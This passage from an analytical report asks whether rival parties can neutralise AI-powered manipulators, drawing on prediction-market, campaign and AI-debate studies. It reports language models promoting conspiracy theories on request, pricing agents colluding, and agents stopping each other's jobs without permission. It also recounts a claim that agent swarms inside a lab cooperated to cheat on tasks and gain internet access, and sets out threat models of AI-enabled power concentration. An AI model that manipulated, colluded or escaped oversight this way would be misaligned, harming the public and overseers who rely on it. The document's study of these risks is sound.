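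Rivals need to be able to investigate a manipulator's claims as well as advertise their own, and they need an audience that can take in the results. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that evidence is free to produce and open to everyone, and that nobody can drown out the others with useless messages. An AI that makes 37 checkable claims in a short conversation makes that last assumption doubtful, because a rival's accurate correction may be one more message that nobody has time to read. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision maker can always reach the right choice by relying on two well-informed opponents when misreporting is prohibitively difficult, but AI has made many kinds of evidence easy to fake.

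### Advisers with different biases

People may increasingly get their evidence from AI systems that serve their own interests or their makers'. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) asks whether a user could benefit from competition among several biased systems. Its example is a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model's objectives include the patient's recovery, but also the use of its sponsor's drug.

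Suppose model A values each treatment at its benefit to the patient, plus 2 points if it is drug A, and model B does the same but adds the 2 points for drug B. On average, they value either drug at its benefit to the patient plus 1. The extra point is the same for both drugs, so the average ranks them exactly as the doctor would. Collina and colleagues proved that if some weighted mix of the models' aims matches the user's in this way, the user can do as well in equilibrium as with one perfectly loyal model. The proof assumes that a loyal model could have led her to the best choice, that she knows how each model will behave, and that she responds sensibly.

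Averaging does not cancel a bias that all the models share. If the best treatment is no drug at all, the average still adds a point to each drug but not to doing nothing. Adding models helps only if they have different biases.

The researchers tested the idea on survey data and found that a mix of language models' answers could match a person's opinions better than any single model's did. This result supports the assumption that useful mixes exist, but it doesn't show that competing companies would behave as the theory predicts.

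Adding rivals helps more in some of these models than it did in the election. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), equally placed parties each reveal information about their own proposal, and they reach full disclosure only as their number grows without limit. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), the audience picks one source to deal with, and gets the whole benefit of the information if the sources are even slightly unsure of each other's aims. People have behaved broadly as such models suggest in at least one laboratory test. Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* found that two competing parties revealed more in total than one.

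### Traders who profit from a manipulator

A manipulator's losses in a market can pay for the research that defeats him. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market where people bet on a question that matters to policy, such as how much a new law would reduce emissions. One trader is willing to lose money to make the price mislead policy makers.

The other traders know the manipulator may be in the market, but not exactly what price he wants. They allow for the push they expect from him, just as the diners subtracted 50 reviews from every restaurant's total, so that push has no effect on the price. The part they can't predict moves the price away from the asset's true value at random. Anyone who knows the true value can profit from those errors, so more people find it worthwhile to do the research.

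In a simplified version of the type of model that Hanson and Oprea adapted, if n traders do the research, the price removes n / (n + 1) of the uncertainty about the true value, measured as variance. Each of these traders earns M / ((n + 1)√n), where M is proportional to the typical size of uninformed trades. In this example, the research costs £1,000.

| | M | Traders who do the research | What each earns before costs | Uncertainty removed |
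|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulator | £4,000 | 1 | £2,000 | 50% |
| Unpredictable manipulator | £12,000 | 4 | £1,200 | 80% |

Without the manipulator, only one person does the research, because a second researcher would bring earnings down to £943 each. The manipulator's trades make research profitable for three more people, and the price becomes more accurate than it would be without him.

*Rah Price Manipulators*, a blog post defending the model, stresses that this result holds only on average. On a particular day, a manipulator's purchase can still raise the price, because other traders can't tell whether he knows something. That may be enough to influence a parliament that votes that afternoon. The post responds to the worry that polluters would gladly lose money in a climate market to defeat a law, and it concedes that the theory offers no absolute guarantee. In one laboratory market,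 described in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), well-funded manipulators misled forecasters who relied on the price.

The model also assumes that the price doesn't change the true value. If a bank's falling share price frightens depositors into withdrawing their money, a manipulator who drives the price down may cause the failure he was pretending to predict. A trader who bet against him because the bank's accounts were sound would then lose money, so a trader who foresaw the withdrawals would join him instead.

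### Norms, laws and earlier manipulators

Most of social life has no market price for a rival to correct, so the counter-argument there often relies on norms and laws. According to this argument, people seldom prosper for long through fraud because societies have had centuries to make it unprofitable. If a fraud earns £10,000 and carries a fine of £50,000, it pays only when the chance of being caught is below 20%. When a new trick gets round the rules, others copy it until it becomes a nuisance, and then the rules change. For example, students began handing in essays written by ChatGPT because it worked, and schools can respond by holding more supervised exams.

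That response removes the cheaters' advantage, but honest students lose the chance to write a long essay at home. It also comes after the damage, so it offers little protection against a trick that only needs to work once.

A deeper objection is that laws depend on people who would obey them even if they could get away with breaking them. A country can control corruption when most of its police officers, judges and auditors refuse bribes on principle. If AI systems did much of that work and followed rules only when doing so benefited them, enforcement would be far harder. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares human property in a world of powerful AI to a city where mice own most of the property. One can predict that the city's laws will change, though not how the arrangement would end. The supplement also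 counts any number of AI copies as a single AI if they don't seriously compete with each other, so even a million such copies would include no rivals.

Another informal argument is that an AI would be competing with established manipulators, who should already have found the easy ways to influence people. States and parties have long used school curricula, public broadcasting, subsidised media, patronage and propaganda to shape opinion, as Kunievsky describes, and advertisers have tried to influence consumers for just as long.

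The history of advertising partly supports the idea that rival manipulators cancel one another out. *Markets for Rhetorical Services* describes the first mass-market advertising campaign in the United States, in which the makers of a patent medicine called Dr. Shoop's Restorative promoted it with pamphlets full of lies. The pamphlets sold a lot of tonic at first. Then other firms copied them, customers realised that anybody could make such claims, and the advertising market essentially collapsed. The liars lost their advantage, but firms with honest products could no longer use pamphlets to convince customers either.

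Earlier manipulators can have taken only the gains that their tools made worthwhile. Kunievsky calls those tools blunt and slow, and expects AI to make persuasion cheaper and more precise. If winning a vote costs $100 and is worth $80 to a party, the party leaves that voter alone, but it would start campaigning if the cost fell to $60. Simon cites an estimate that AI cuts the cost of persuasion by a quarter to a half, which suggests that it has so far made some new gains worth pursuing, but not many. Every party that can hire the same AI will be able to pursue those gains at about the same time.

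## Has competition neutralised manipulators in practice?

Researchers can tell whether rivals have cancelled out a manipulator only if they know what would have happened without the manipulation. Prediction markets come close to showing them. The price gives the crowd's estimate from minute to minute, a researcher can push it in a random direction, and any trader who thinks the new price is wrong can profit by pushing it back. Election campaigns are harder to study because nobody can rerun an election without one side's campaign.

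### Planted bets

New Yorkers bet on elections long before there were opinion polls. In 1916 they bet about $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party officials placed large bets, and newspapers sometimes accused them of betting to make their candidate look stronger. In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) collected betting odds from 1880 to 1944 and examined 19 such accusations.

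In presidential races, the Democrat's implied chance of winning fell by about two percentage points after an alleged Republican attempt to manipulate the betting odds, and recovered by the next day. It rose by about 12 points after an alleged Democratic attempt, and fell back into its earlier range within days. When Rhode and Strumpf added races for governor and mayor, the odds were still somewhat high five days after an alleged Democratic attempt. But an accusation doesn't prove that anyone manipulated the odds, and some of these movements may have followed real news.

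A clearer case came from TradeSports, an online market where people could bet on George W. Bush's re-election in 2004. On 15 October, one trader's sales drove Bush's implied chance of winning from 54% to 10% in a few minutes. Three minutes after the selling stopped, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. The price took about 45 minutes to recover from an attack in September that had lowered it by 13 points.

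Rhode and Strumpf estimate that the October trader would have lost over a tenth of his money by buying back what he sold. But he had put in only about $20,000, and the press covered the attack widely. A full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal*, one of the papers that reported it, would have cost $200,000. If he wanted publicity rather than a lasting change in the price, the other traders did not stop him from getting it.

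To rule out real news as the cause, one of the two researchers made his own trades in the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential campaign. On 11 evenings he bought shares in one of the candidates, whom he chose using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index. He traded late, when few people were watching, and spent $3,116 in all, about 2% of everything traded in those markets. Prices moved by an average of 4% in the first half hour. Half of that change had reversed within two hours, and all of it within twelve.

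### Pushes that lasted two months

Results like these persuaded many economists that manipulation fades quickly. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) tested this idea on a far larger scale, using 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet with a currency they could donate to charity but not cash in. The researchers raised the price by five percentage points in about a third of the markets, lowered it by five in another third and left the rest alone. They then compared the raised markets with the lowered ones.

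| Time since the bets | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Share of the push that had disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | None |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Other traders pushed back, but most of the effect survived for two months. The result probably differs from Iowa's partly because fewer people were watching. About a thousand people traded in the Iowa markets, which concerned a famous election, while the average Manifold market had 27 traders. The size of the price change may matter too, since a rise from 50% to 55% looks more like ordinary trading than a fall of 44 points in a few minutes. Rhode and Strumpf also had only 11 evenings of trades, too few to detect a small effect that lasted for weeks.

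Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation is that traders learn from the price. Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening and sees the price rise from 50% to 55%. She may suspect the buyer knows something and raise her estimate to 53%. She will then bet against the price only until it falls to 53%.

Traders often have good reason to doubt whether a large bet is manipulation. In October 2024, bets worth about $30 million on Donald Trump moved the odds on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, and some commentators suspected manipulation. The French trader behind the bets said he wanted only to make money and had commissioned his own polls. Trump won, and the trader made a profit. Anyone who had bet against him on the assumption that he was manipulating the market would have lost money.

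Some markets recovered faster than others.

| Feature of the market | Share of the push gone after a week, with the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had traded in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| The forecasting site Metaculus had the same question | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median total trading volume | 31% | 19% |

The comparison with Metaculus is the most useful for the argument from rivals. Traders who could look up another estimate had less need to rely on a price that someone might have manipulated. But only the difference for recent trading was significant at the 5% level, and the researchers did not assign these features at random, so the busier markets may have differed in other ways.

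The effect also appeared with real money. In a follow-up with 110 markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by four points at an average cost of $15.72. The effect shrank substantially over six days but did not disappear. Nobody has run the same experiment on the largest markets, where the researchers expect a price change of a given size to last longer because it would cost rivals more to reverse and an expensive bet might look better informed.

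### A third of the money

Laboratory markets let researchers decide how strong the manipulator is. In 2006 Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter gave some traders a bonus that rose with the market price. The other traders knew that those with bonuses would want a high price and allowed for it, as in Hanson and Oprea's model. The price was as accurate as it was without the bonuses.

Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008), in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, paid manipulators to mislead outsiders who were using the price to make forecasts. The manipulators tried to move the price, but the outsiders' forecasts became no less accurate. However, the manipulators had weak incentives, because each bore the losses from their own bad trades while all of them benefited if the outsiders guessed wrong.

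Deck and colleagues designed their experiment to remove these weaknesses. Eight ordinary traders each had 300 units of money and a clue that was right two thirds of the time. A single manipulator had 1,200 units, a third of the total, and knew the right answer. He was paid only according to how wrong the forecasters were.

Without a manipulator, the average price had a correlation of 0.69 with the best estimate possible from all eight clues. The correlation was 0.59 in a version where the ordinary traders had more money, and 0.02 in the version with manipulators, where the price carried practically no information. Unaccepted offers still held some information, because the manipulator mostly affected completed trades. The researchers ran only one session of each version, so the exact figures may partly depend on who took part.

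A simulation in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) suggests a similar scale. A biased trader needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error in the price, and the error was temporary. The threshold depends on how the researchers set up the simulated traders. Together, the simulation and the Manifold experiment suggest that a manipulator needs either a great deal of money or a market that few people watch.

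Suspicion of manipulation can also harm people who rely on a market, even when nobody is manipulating it. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* describes an experiment in which managers used market prices to choose a policy. Managers who merely suspected manipulation trusted the price less and made worse decisions, as the farmers did when they mistook honest warnings for tricks.

### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

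All these manipulators tried to move a price without changing the event people were betting on. In February 2026 Polymarket introduced a contract on an event that was easy to change. It paid $1 if the price of Bitcoin was higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose Bitcoin is slightly below its starting price with ten seconds left, and the contract costs 20 cents. A manipulator buys 20,000 contracts for $4,000. She then buys enough Bitcoin to lift its price just above the starting level, and collects $20,000. If she loses $3,000 when she sells the Bitcoin, she still makes $13,000.

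Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found strong signs of settlement manipulation. After the contract launched, net buying or selling in the last ten seconds before settlement rose by about 50% on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The researchers identified about 1,600 periods with unusually heavy trading at the end. When that trading went against a side that the market had given at least a 90% chance, the favourite lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods.

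In the closest contests, traders on Binance had reversed about a quarter of the last-second price movement ten seconds later, but by then the contract's outcome was fixed. Over two months, 821 accounts out of roughly 243,000 made $8.2 million in the suspicious periods, while small traders lost $7.6 million. Dai and colleagues identified these accounts by their profits, so the group probably includes some people who were only lucky. The evidence from overturned favourites doesn't depend on how the accounts were selected.

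A rule change curbed the manipulation that rival traders had failed to stop. In August Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, and it soon extended the averaging period to the final 60 seconds, so a price push in the last ten seconds now counts for only a sixth as much. After the change, heavy trading at the end no longer made underdogs win more often than usual. The 921 accounts identified by the same method made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because lucky traders seldom stay lucky, but luck doesn't explain why underdogs stopped winning unusually often when late trading was heavy.

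The evidence on political markets in 2026 is much weaker. Before the American midterm elections, experts quoted in *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (The Straits Times, 2026) said that people might take extreme measures to sway the odds. They also worried that voters would trust the odds too much and cry fraud if the results differed. A fake poll caused alarm in August, but *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets and the midterms* (Allyn, 2026) reports that it may not have been an attempt to rig the markets. A convincing fake poll would be a clever way to rig one, because Rasooly and Rozzi's traders recovered faster when they could consult an outside estimate, and a fake poll corrupts that estimate.

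### Campaigns that cancel and voters who don't move

Political campaigns often seem to change very little. This could be because rivals cancel each other out, as some people argue, or because campaigns don't persuade voters. If two campaigns spend heavily and the polls stay level, each may have won over 5% of voters from the other, or neither may have persuaded anyone. A campaign with much better tools could gain a lot in the first case but might gain nothing in the second.

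Field experiments can help distinguish persuasion that has little effect from persuasion that a rival offsets. If a campaign visits randomly chosen households, its rival's advertisements reach visited and unvisited households alike, so comparing the two groups still shows the effect of the visits. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections was zero. Offsetting by rivals alone cannot explain this result, because the comparison would still have shown what the campaign added.

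Most voters seem to have already made up their minds, usually along party lines. Campaign contact worked better in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where party labels give less guidance. It also had some effect when campaigns reached people long before a general election, but that effect faded by election day. These voters had already heard a good deal from both sides, so the experiments measured only the effect of a little more campaigning. A campaign that stopped altogether might still have lost votes.

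Evidence from television advertising gives more support to the idea that competing campaigns cancel each other out. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) studied American elections from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing neighbouring counties in different television markets, where viewers saw different advertisements. They measured how many more advertisements each side showed than its opponent. A side that shows 6,000 against its opponent's 5,000 has an advantage of 1,000, and if both sides show the same number, the advantage is zero however large that number is.

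A larger advertising advantage did win votes, mainly by persuading people rather than by getting supporters to turn out. The effect was much bigger in contests for offices such as state treasurer than in presidential elections. Advertising in a little-known contest can therefore look useless because the two sides advertise equally, while in a presidential election even a large advantage wins few votes. A manipulator with better tools than its rival would have more to gain in the little-known contest.

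Dennis Chong and James Druckman observed cancellation directly in experiments published in 2007. People read arguments for and against limiting a city's growth. Strong arguments included that limits would protect open space and, on the other side, that they would raise housing costs. When people read two equally strong opposing arguments together, their opinions ended up about where they would have been had they read neither. An argument's quality mattered more than its repetition, and a weak argument set against a strong one could backfire.

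In experiments from 2010, Chong and Druckman presented the opposing arguments days or weeks apart. Most people were swayed mainly by the most recent argument, because they had largely forgotten the earlier one. But those who had thought hard about the first argument tended to stick with it. A rival with equally good arguments may therefore fail to counter a manipulator who speaks last, for instance on the night before a vote.

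### AI against AI

AI systems can supply arguments to both sides, so it matters whether the side telling the truth has an advantage. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then talked to an AI that argued for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false.

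| AI system | Rise in belief when told to argue for the theory | Fall in belief when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |

When the AI was free to lie, it could promote a theory about as well as debunk one. People who heard it argue for the theory also rated its arguments more highly than people who heard it argue against. Requiring it to be accurate made it less than half as effective at promoting the theory, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. It could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context.

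In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in a theory by 16 to 23 points when told to promote it. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points. Safeguards like GPT-5.2's do little to restrain a manipulator who can choose another model.

After the conversations with the unsafeguarded GPT-4o, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a second AI then rebutted the first one's false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about six points below its starting level, which is good evidence that this kind of persuasion can be reversed. But the second AI could address the exact false claims each person had heard, it responded immediately, and the first AI had no chance to reply. A real rival might respond days later, without access to what the manipulator had said in private.

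Debunking did have a larger effect than promotion on what people said they would share. Participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Debunking reduced the share willing to post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points and increased the share willing to post against it by 22. When the AI promoted the theory, the share willing to post in favour rose by at most nine points, which could have been chance. Costello and colleagues infer that debunking bots may have an advantage over promoting bots where the two compete. They did not test this, since each participant heard from only one side before writing the second post.

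In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two copies of a language model argued for different answers to a question about a story that the human judge had not read. The models could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor the debate. Making the debaters more persuasive tended to help judges choose correctly.

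This supports Milgrom and Roberts's argument that opposed parties can inform an audience when neither can forge the evidence. The debaters were equally capable, though, and the judges had no political loyalties or feelings about the answers. They also paid attention to both sides, which few people do online.

AI fact-checks without a debate have done less well in at least one experiment. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues reported in 2024 that a version of ChatGPT identified 90% of false political headlines, yet showing people its verdicts did not significantly improve their ability to tell true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly called a true headline false, people believed the headline less. Later models make fewer such mistakes, but manipulators also have good reason to target a fact-checker that people trust.

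### Facing a stronger manipulator

In most of these tests, the manipulator was no stronger than his rivals, and manipulators did better when they were stronger. In Iowa and on TradeSports, other traders had enough money and knowledge to reverse the effect of the manipulator's bets. When Deck and colleagues gave their manipulator the right answer and more money than any other trader, the market became useless. In Chong and Druckman's study, equally strong arguments cancelled out, but a strong argument beat a weak one. These results therefore give little reason to expect rivals to stop an AI that is far ahead of them.

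Resistance that comes from the audience should carry over better to stronger manipulators. The voters in Kalla and Broockman's experiments did not need a rival campaign to keep them loyal to their party, and people forget even strong arguments. But the campaigns in those experiments used methods such as canvassing, mail and telephone calls. Conversations with AI have since moved voters' stated preferences further. A stronger manipulator could also counter forgetting by repeating its message or saving it for the last day of the campaign.

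Polymarket's new rule is more promising because it reduced what anyone, however skilled, could earn by pushing the price at the last second. Making the change required a public record of every trade, researchers who studied that record and a company willing to change its product. The rule came six months after the contract launched.

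## When would competition fail to neutralise a manipulator?

Polymarket's traders failed to stop the manipulation of the Bitcoin contract because they had too little time to respond. A manipulator can escape rivals in several other ways, some of which don't require much skill.

### A lead in capability

The lead a manipulator can gain depends on what AI his rivals can obtain. At the least, they can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares these with the best models that companies sell access to. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

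The lag in hacking ability seems somewhat longer. Barry measured it at six to seven months for the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) estimates four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025, and reports little change since.

Rivals that can pay for closed models are even closer. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 169 on Epoch's index of general ability, with Google's at 166. Companies have also made big advances at almost the same time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both date from April 2026, and they scored 165 and 162 on the index for hacking.

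Whether a lead of a few months matters depends on how much AI improves in those months. Suppose the effectiveness of AI manipulation doubles every d months. A lead of L months then makes each pound the leader spends 2^(L/d) times as effective as a rival's. The contest model gives the leader's chance of beating one rival who values the outcome equally.

| Effectiveness doubles every | Chance of winning with a three-month lead | With a six-month lead |
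|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 54% | 59% |
| 3 months | 67% | 80% |
| 1 month | 89% | 98% |

Today's gaps would give the leader only a slight edge at the slowest of these rates, but would nearly guarantee a win at the fastest. None of the published gaps is for manipulation, where the gap may be smaller. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, the AI lost its advantage over the debaters when it had to write at human speed and length, and a model three months behind can write just as fast as the leader.

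The published gaps could also be smaller than the real ones, since Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar hacking abilities, appeared about five months later (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

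To match a manipulator, a rival needs an equally good model and enough chips to run as many copies of it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A small country or a charity could download the same model as a superpower but run only a tiny fraction as many copies.

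### Changes that outlast the response

Rivals who catch up within months may still be too late. Someone who wins an election by a trick usually stays in office for years, even if journalists expose the trick a week later. Economists call it "lock-in" when a change persists after its cause has stopped.

A norm can become hard to reverse even if no law protects it. In Centola's naming game, removing one or two confederates might have preserved the old name, but only before the group tipped to the new one. After that, a rival would probably have needed a committed minority about as large as the manipulator's to restore the old name.

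Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, fears lock-in on the largest scale. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she described a few companies and governments pulling ahead of the rest as their AI improves. She expects them to gain power less by using robot armies than by turning public opinion against their opponents and striking deals with everyone else.

Anyone who wants to launch a coup or run a giant company today needs the help of thousands of people, any of whom can refuse. Hadshar argues that a small group with enough AI workers would no longer need their consent. AI might also replace the civil servants and journalists who would otherwise raise the alarm. Elections could continue, but biased AI systems might help choose the candidates, and generous state payments might keep voters content while a few people made the important decisions.

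Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, summarises her reasons for doubting that people would unite to stop an extreme concentration of power, even if almost everyone stood to lose from it. Institutions that evolved over centuries may be too slow for AI. People may not notice what is happening, or may be distracted by a war or mass unemployment. Some of the current elite might also grow so rich from AI that they stopped objecting. Hadshar said she would not be very worried about such a concentration of power if AI stayed as capable as it was at the end of 2025.

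Governments are the rivals best placed to stop a company. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes involving just the leader of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to intervene.

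Most of the risk in this estimate involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. The numbers are partly gut feeling, as nonplus says, but the argument that rivals would stop a manipulator is weaker in these cases. A government can close a market or arrest a fraudster without matching his AI, but that protection disappears if the government is the manipulator or is working with him.

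### Losses too small to fight over

Manipulation that is slow, visible and easy to reverse can still succeed if none of its victims finds it worth opposing. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When many people share a benefit, each has a reason to leave the work of securing it to the others.

Suppose a bank can win public acceptance of a new charge that brings it £1 million and costs a million customers £10 each, or £10 million in all. If the customers acted as one and had tools equal to the bank's, the bank would have only a 9% chance of success in the contest model. But a customer who campaigns alone pays the whole cost of the campaign and saves only £10. If each customer decides separately, their combined effort in equilibrium is no greater than that of one person with £10 at stake, and the bank wins 99.999% of the time.

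One large victim can greatly reduce a manipulator's chance of success. If a retailer stood to lose £500,000 from the charge, it would campaign, everyone else would leave the campaigning to the retailer, and the bank's chance of success would fall to 67%.

Olson observed that large groups often solve this problem by making people contribute or by offering something only to members, as a trade union might offer insurance. Taxpayers fund regulators for a similar reason. Becker's taxpayers would also need a way like this to organise.

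AI could make organising much easier. A personal AI assistant might notice a £10 charge and join a complaint without taking any of its owner's time. But a million assistants would then have to work together, which AI agents currently do badly.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested 77 scenarios in which several people needed the same scarce thing, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. In some runs each person had a separate agent, and in others one agent served everybody. Nobody was trying to manipulate anyone. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could send each other messages.

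| Task | Measure | One agent for everyone | A separate agent for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | Share of the best possible result | 64% | 30% |
| Getting software changes approved before a deadline | Share of the best possible result | 92% | 81% |
| Booking urgent patients whose details arrive over several calls | Share of patients handled successfully | 85% | 70% |

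In the budget task, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for one of OpenAI's models. Olson's free riders hold back to save money, which these agents had no reason to do. But a public that relied on such agents might still be as undefended as one that relied on free riders.

In another task, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one person made a special request. The agent that placed the final order had usually been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before the message reached its working memory. Software that made the agent read its messages first fixed most of the failed orders.

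Adding a lead agent also improved the budget teams at every size. Clearer instructions raised the clinic teams' success with Opus 5 from 71% to 95% across all the scenarios, above the 84% a single agent achieved. But someone has to appoint the leader or write the instructions, and there may be no one who can do that for a million strangers' assistants. Giving everyone the same agent avoids this problem, but whoever corrupted that agent would face no rivals.

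### Divided opponents

People who do organise may form several groups that distrust each other. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models this as a series of battles between two sides. The paper is about the struggle over AI that replaces workers, but the mathematics applies to any common threat.

Suppose the opponents form m groups, the other side forms n groups, and the other side is s times as strong in total. Each side's strength is split equally among its groups, so a group from a divided side tends to lose its battles. The opponents win the conflict if they get n battles ahead and lose it if they fall m behind. Writing k for sm/n, their chance of winning a battle is 1 / (1 + k), and their chance of winning the whole conflict is

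q = (1 − k^m) / (1 − k^(m + n))

or m / (m + n) if k = 1. Against a single, united manipulator (n = 1), this gives the following results.

| Opponents | Their chance if he is as strong as all of them combined | If he is twice as strong |
|---|---|---|
| United | 50% | 33% |
| Two groups | 43% | 24% |
| Five groups | 20% | 10% |

Uniting has a price, since groups must compromise and put up with people they dislike. In the model, each member pays a cost c to unite and gains b in every later year if their side wins. If they discount the future at a rate r, uniting pays when

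(q united − q divided) × b / (eʳ − 1) > c

If the five groups face an equally strong manipulator, with b = 10 and c = 20, they unite when they discount the future at 10% a year, because the expected gain from uniting is 29. At 20% a year the gain is only 14, so they stay apart.

The groups' beliefs about the manipulator's strength matter as much as their patience, because he can keep them from uniting by seeming either harmless or unbeatable. If they think he has only a fifth of their combined strength, they expect to win 83% of the time whether or not they unite. If they think he is twenty times as strong as they are, they expect uniting to raise their chance of winning only from 1% to 5%, which is too small a gain to justify it.

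Park and Tegmark's main example is the response of digital artists to AI image generators. In 2022 some artists wanted to fight the technology at once, while others thought people were exaggerating the threat and chose to wait. AI-generated pictures improved greatly within a year, and many artists lost income. Park and Tegmark call their historical evidence preliminary, and a few well-chosen cases can't show how often such divisions decide the outcome.

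Their own formula also shows that unity isn't always best. Against a manipulator with a tenth of their strength, five separate groups win 98% of the time, compared with 91% for a united side, because the manipulator has to defeat them one after another. Separate rivals are also harder to corrupt all at once. Partly for this reason, Hadshar is wary of putting all AI development into one international institution, and prefers an international body that buys from several competing developers.

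### Rivals who don't oppose

Having several rivals helps less if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose three AI fact-checkers each miss one trick in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one trick in a thousand gets past all three. If the fact-checkers are copies of one model with the same blind spot, one in ten does.

AI agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents chose between two roads that get slower as traffic grows. A shared forecast of what others would do led the agents to avoid the emptier road. Their average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80.

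*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a similar failure in one test, where agents that all saw the same record of an earlier success made the same choice in all 24 runs. One way to make them differ was to give each agent a private random number, with a rule that sent some of them elsewhere. Without something like this, whoever writes the forecast or record that the agents see can influence all of them at once.

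Rivals may also find that they do better by working together. Suppose two petrol stations each earn £60 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns £100 for a day, and then a price war leaves both with £40 a day. After four days, the station that undercut has earned £220, compared with £240 if it had left its price alone. Owners who look far enough ahead can therefore keep prices high without speaking to each other.

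Pricing software has learned to collude. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that simple learning algorithms in a simulated market settled on prices above the competitive level and punished any rival that cut its price. In 2024 Sara Fish and colleagues found that pricing agents based on language models also reached high prices without instructions to collude. Researchers studying German petrol stations found that, in places with two stations, profit margins rose only if both appeared to use pricing algorithms.

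Communication can make collusion easier. In 2025 Kushal Agrawal and colleagues had language models act as sellers in a simulated auction market, and the models that could message each other colluded more. AI agents have also cooperated against their developer's wishes outside such tests. According to a 2026 post by Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, swarms of agents inside OpenAI worked together that summer to cheat on tasks and gain access to the internet.

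AI systems that serve opposing parties have less to agree on than colluding sellers, who all want a higher price. A member of any cartel can also gain by cheating the others. Current agents also coordinate poorly. In Paliskara and colleagues' budget task, agents from OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba stopped or cut back each other's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. None of these experiments tested whether AI systems would collude to manipulate a public.

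A manipulator can also give a rival something in return for standing aside. Binder's deal-making AI would do this openly, by finding an offer that leaves the rival better off than a fight would.

### When faking is cheaper than checking

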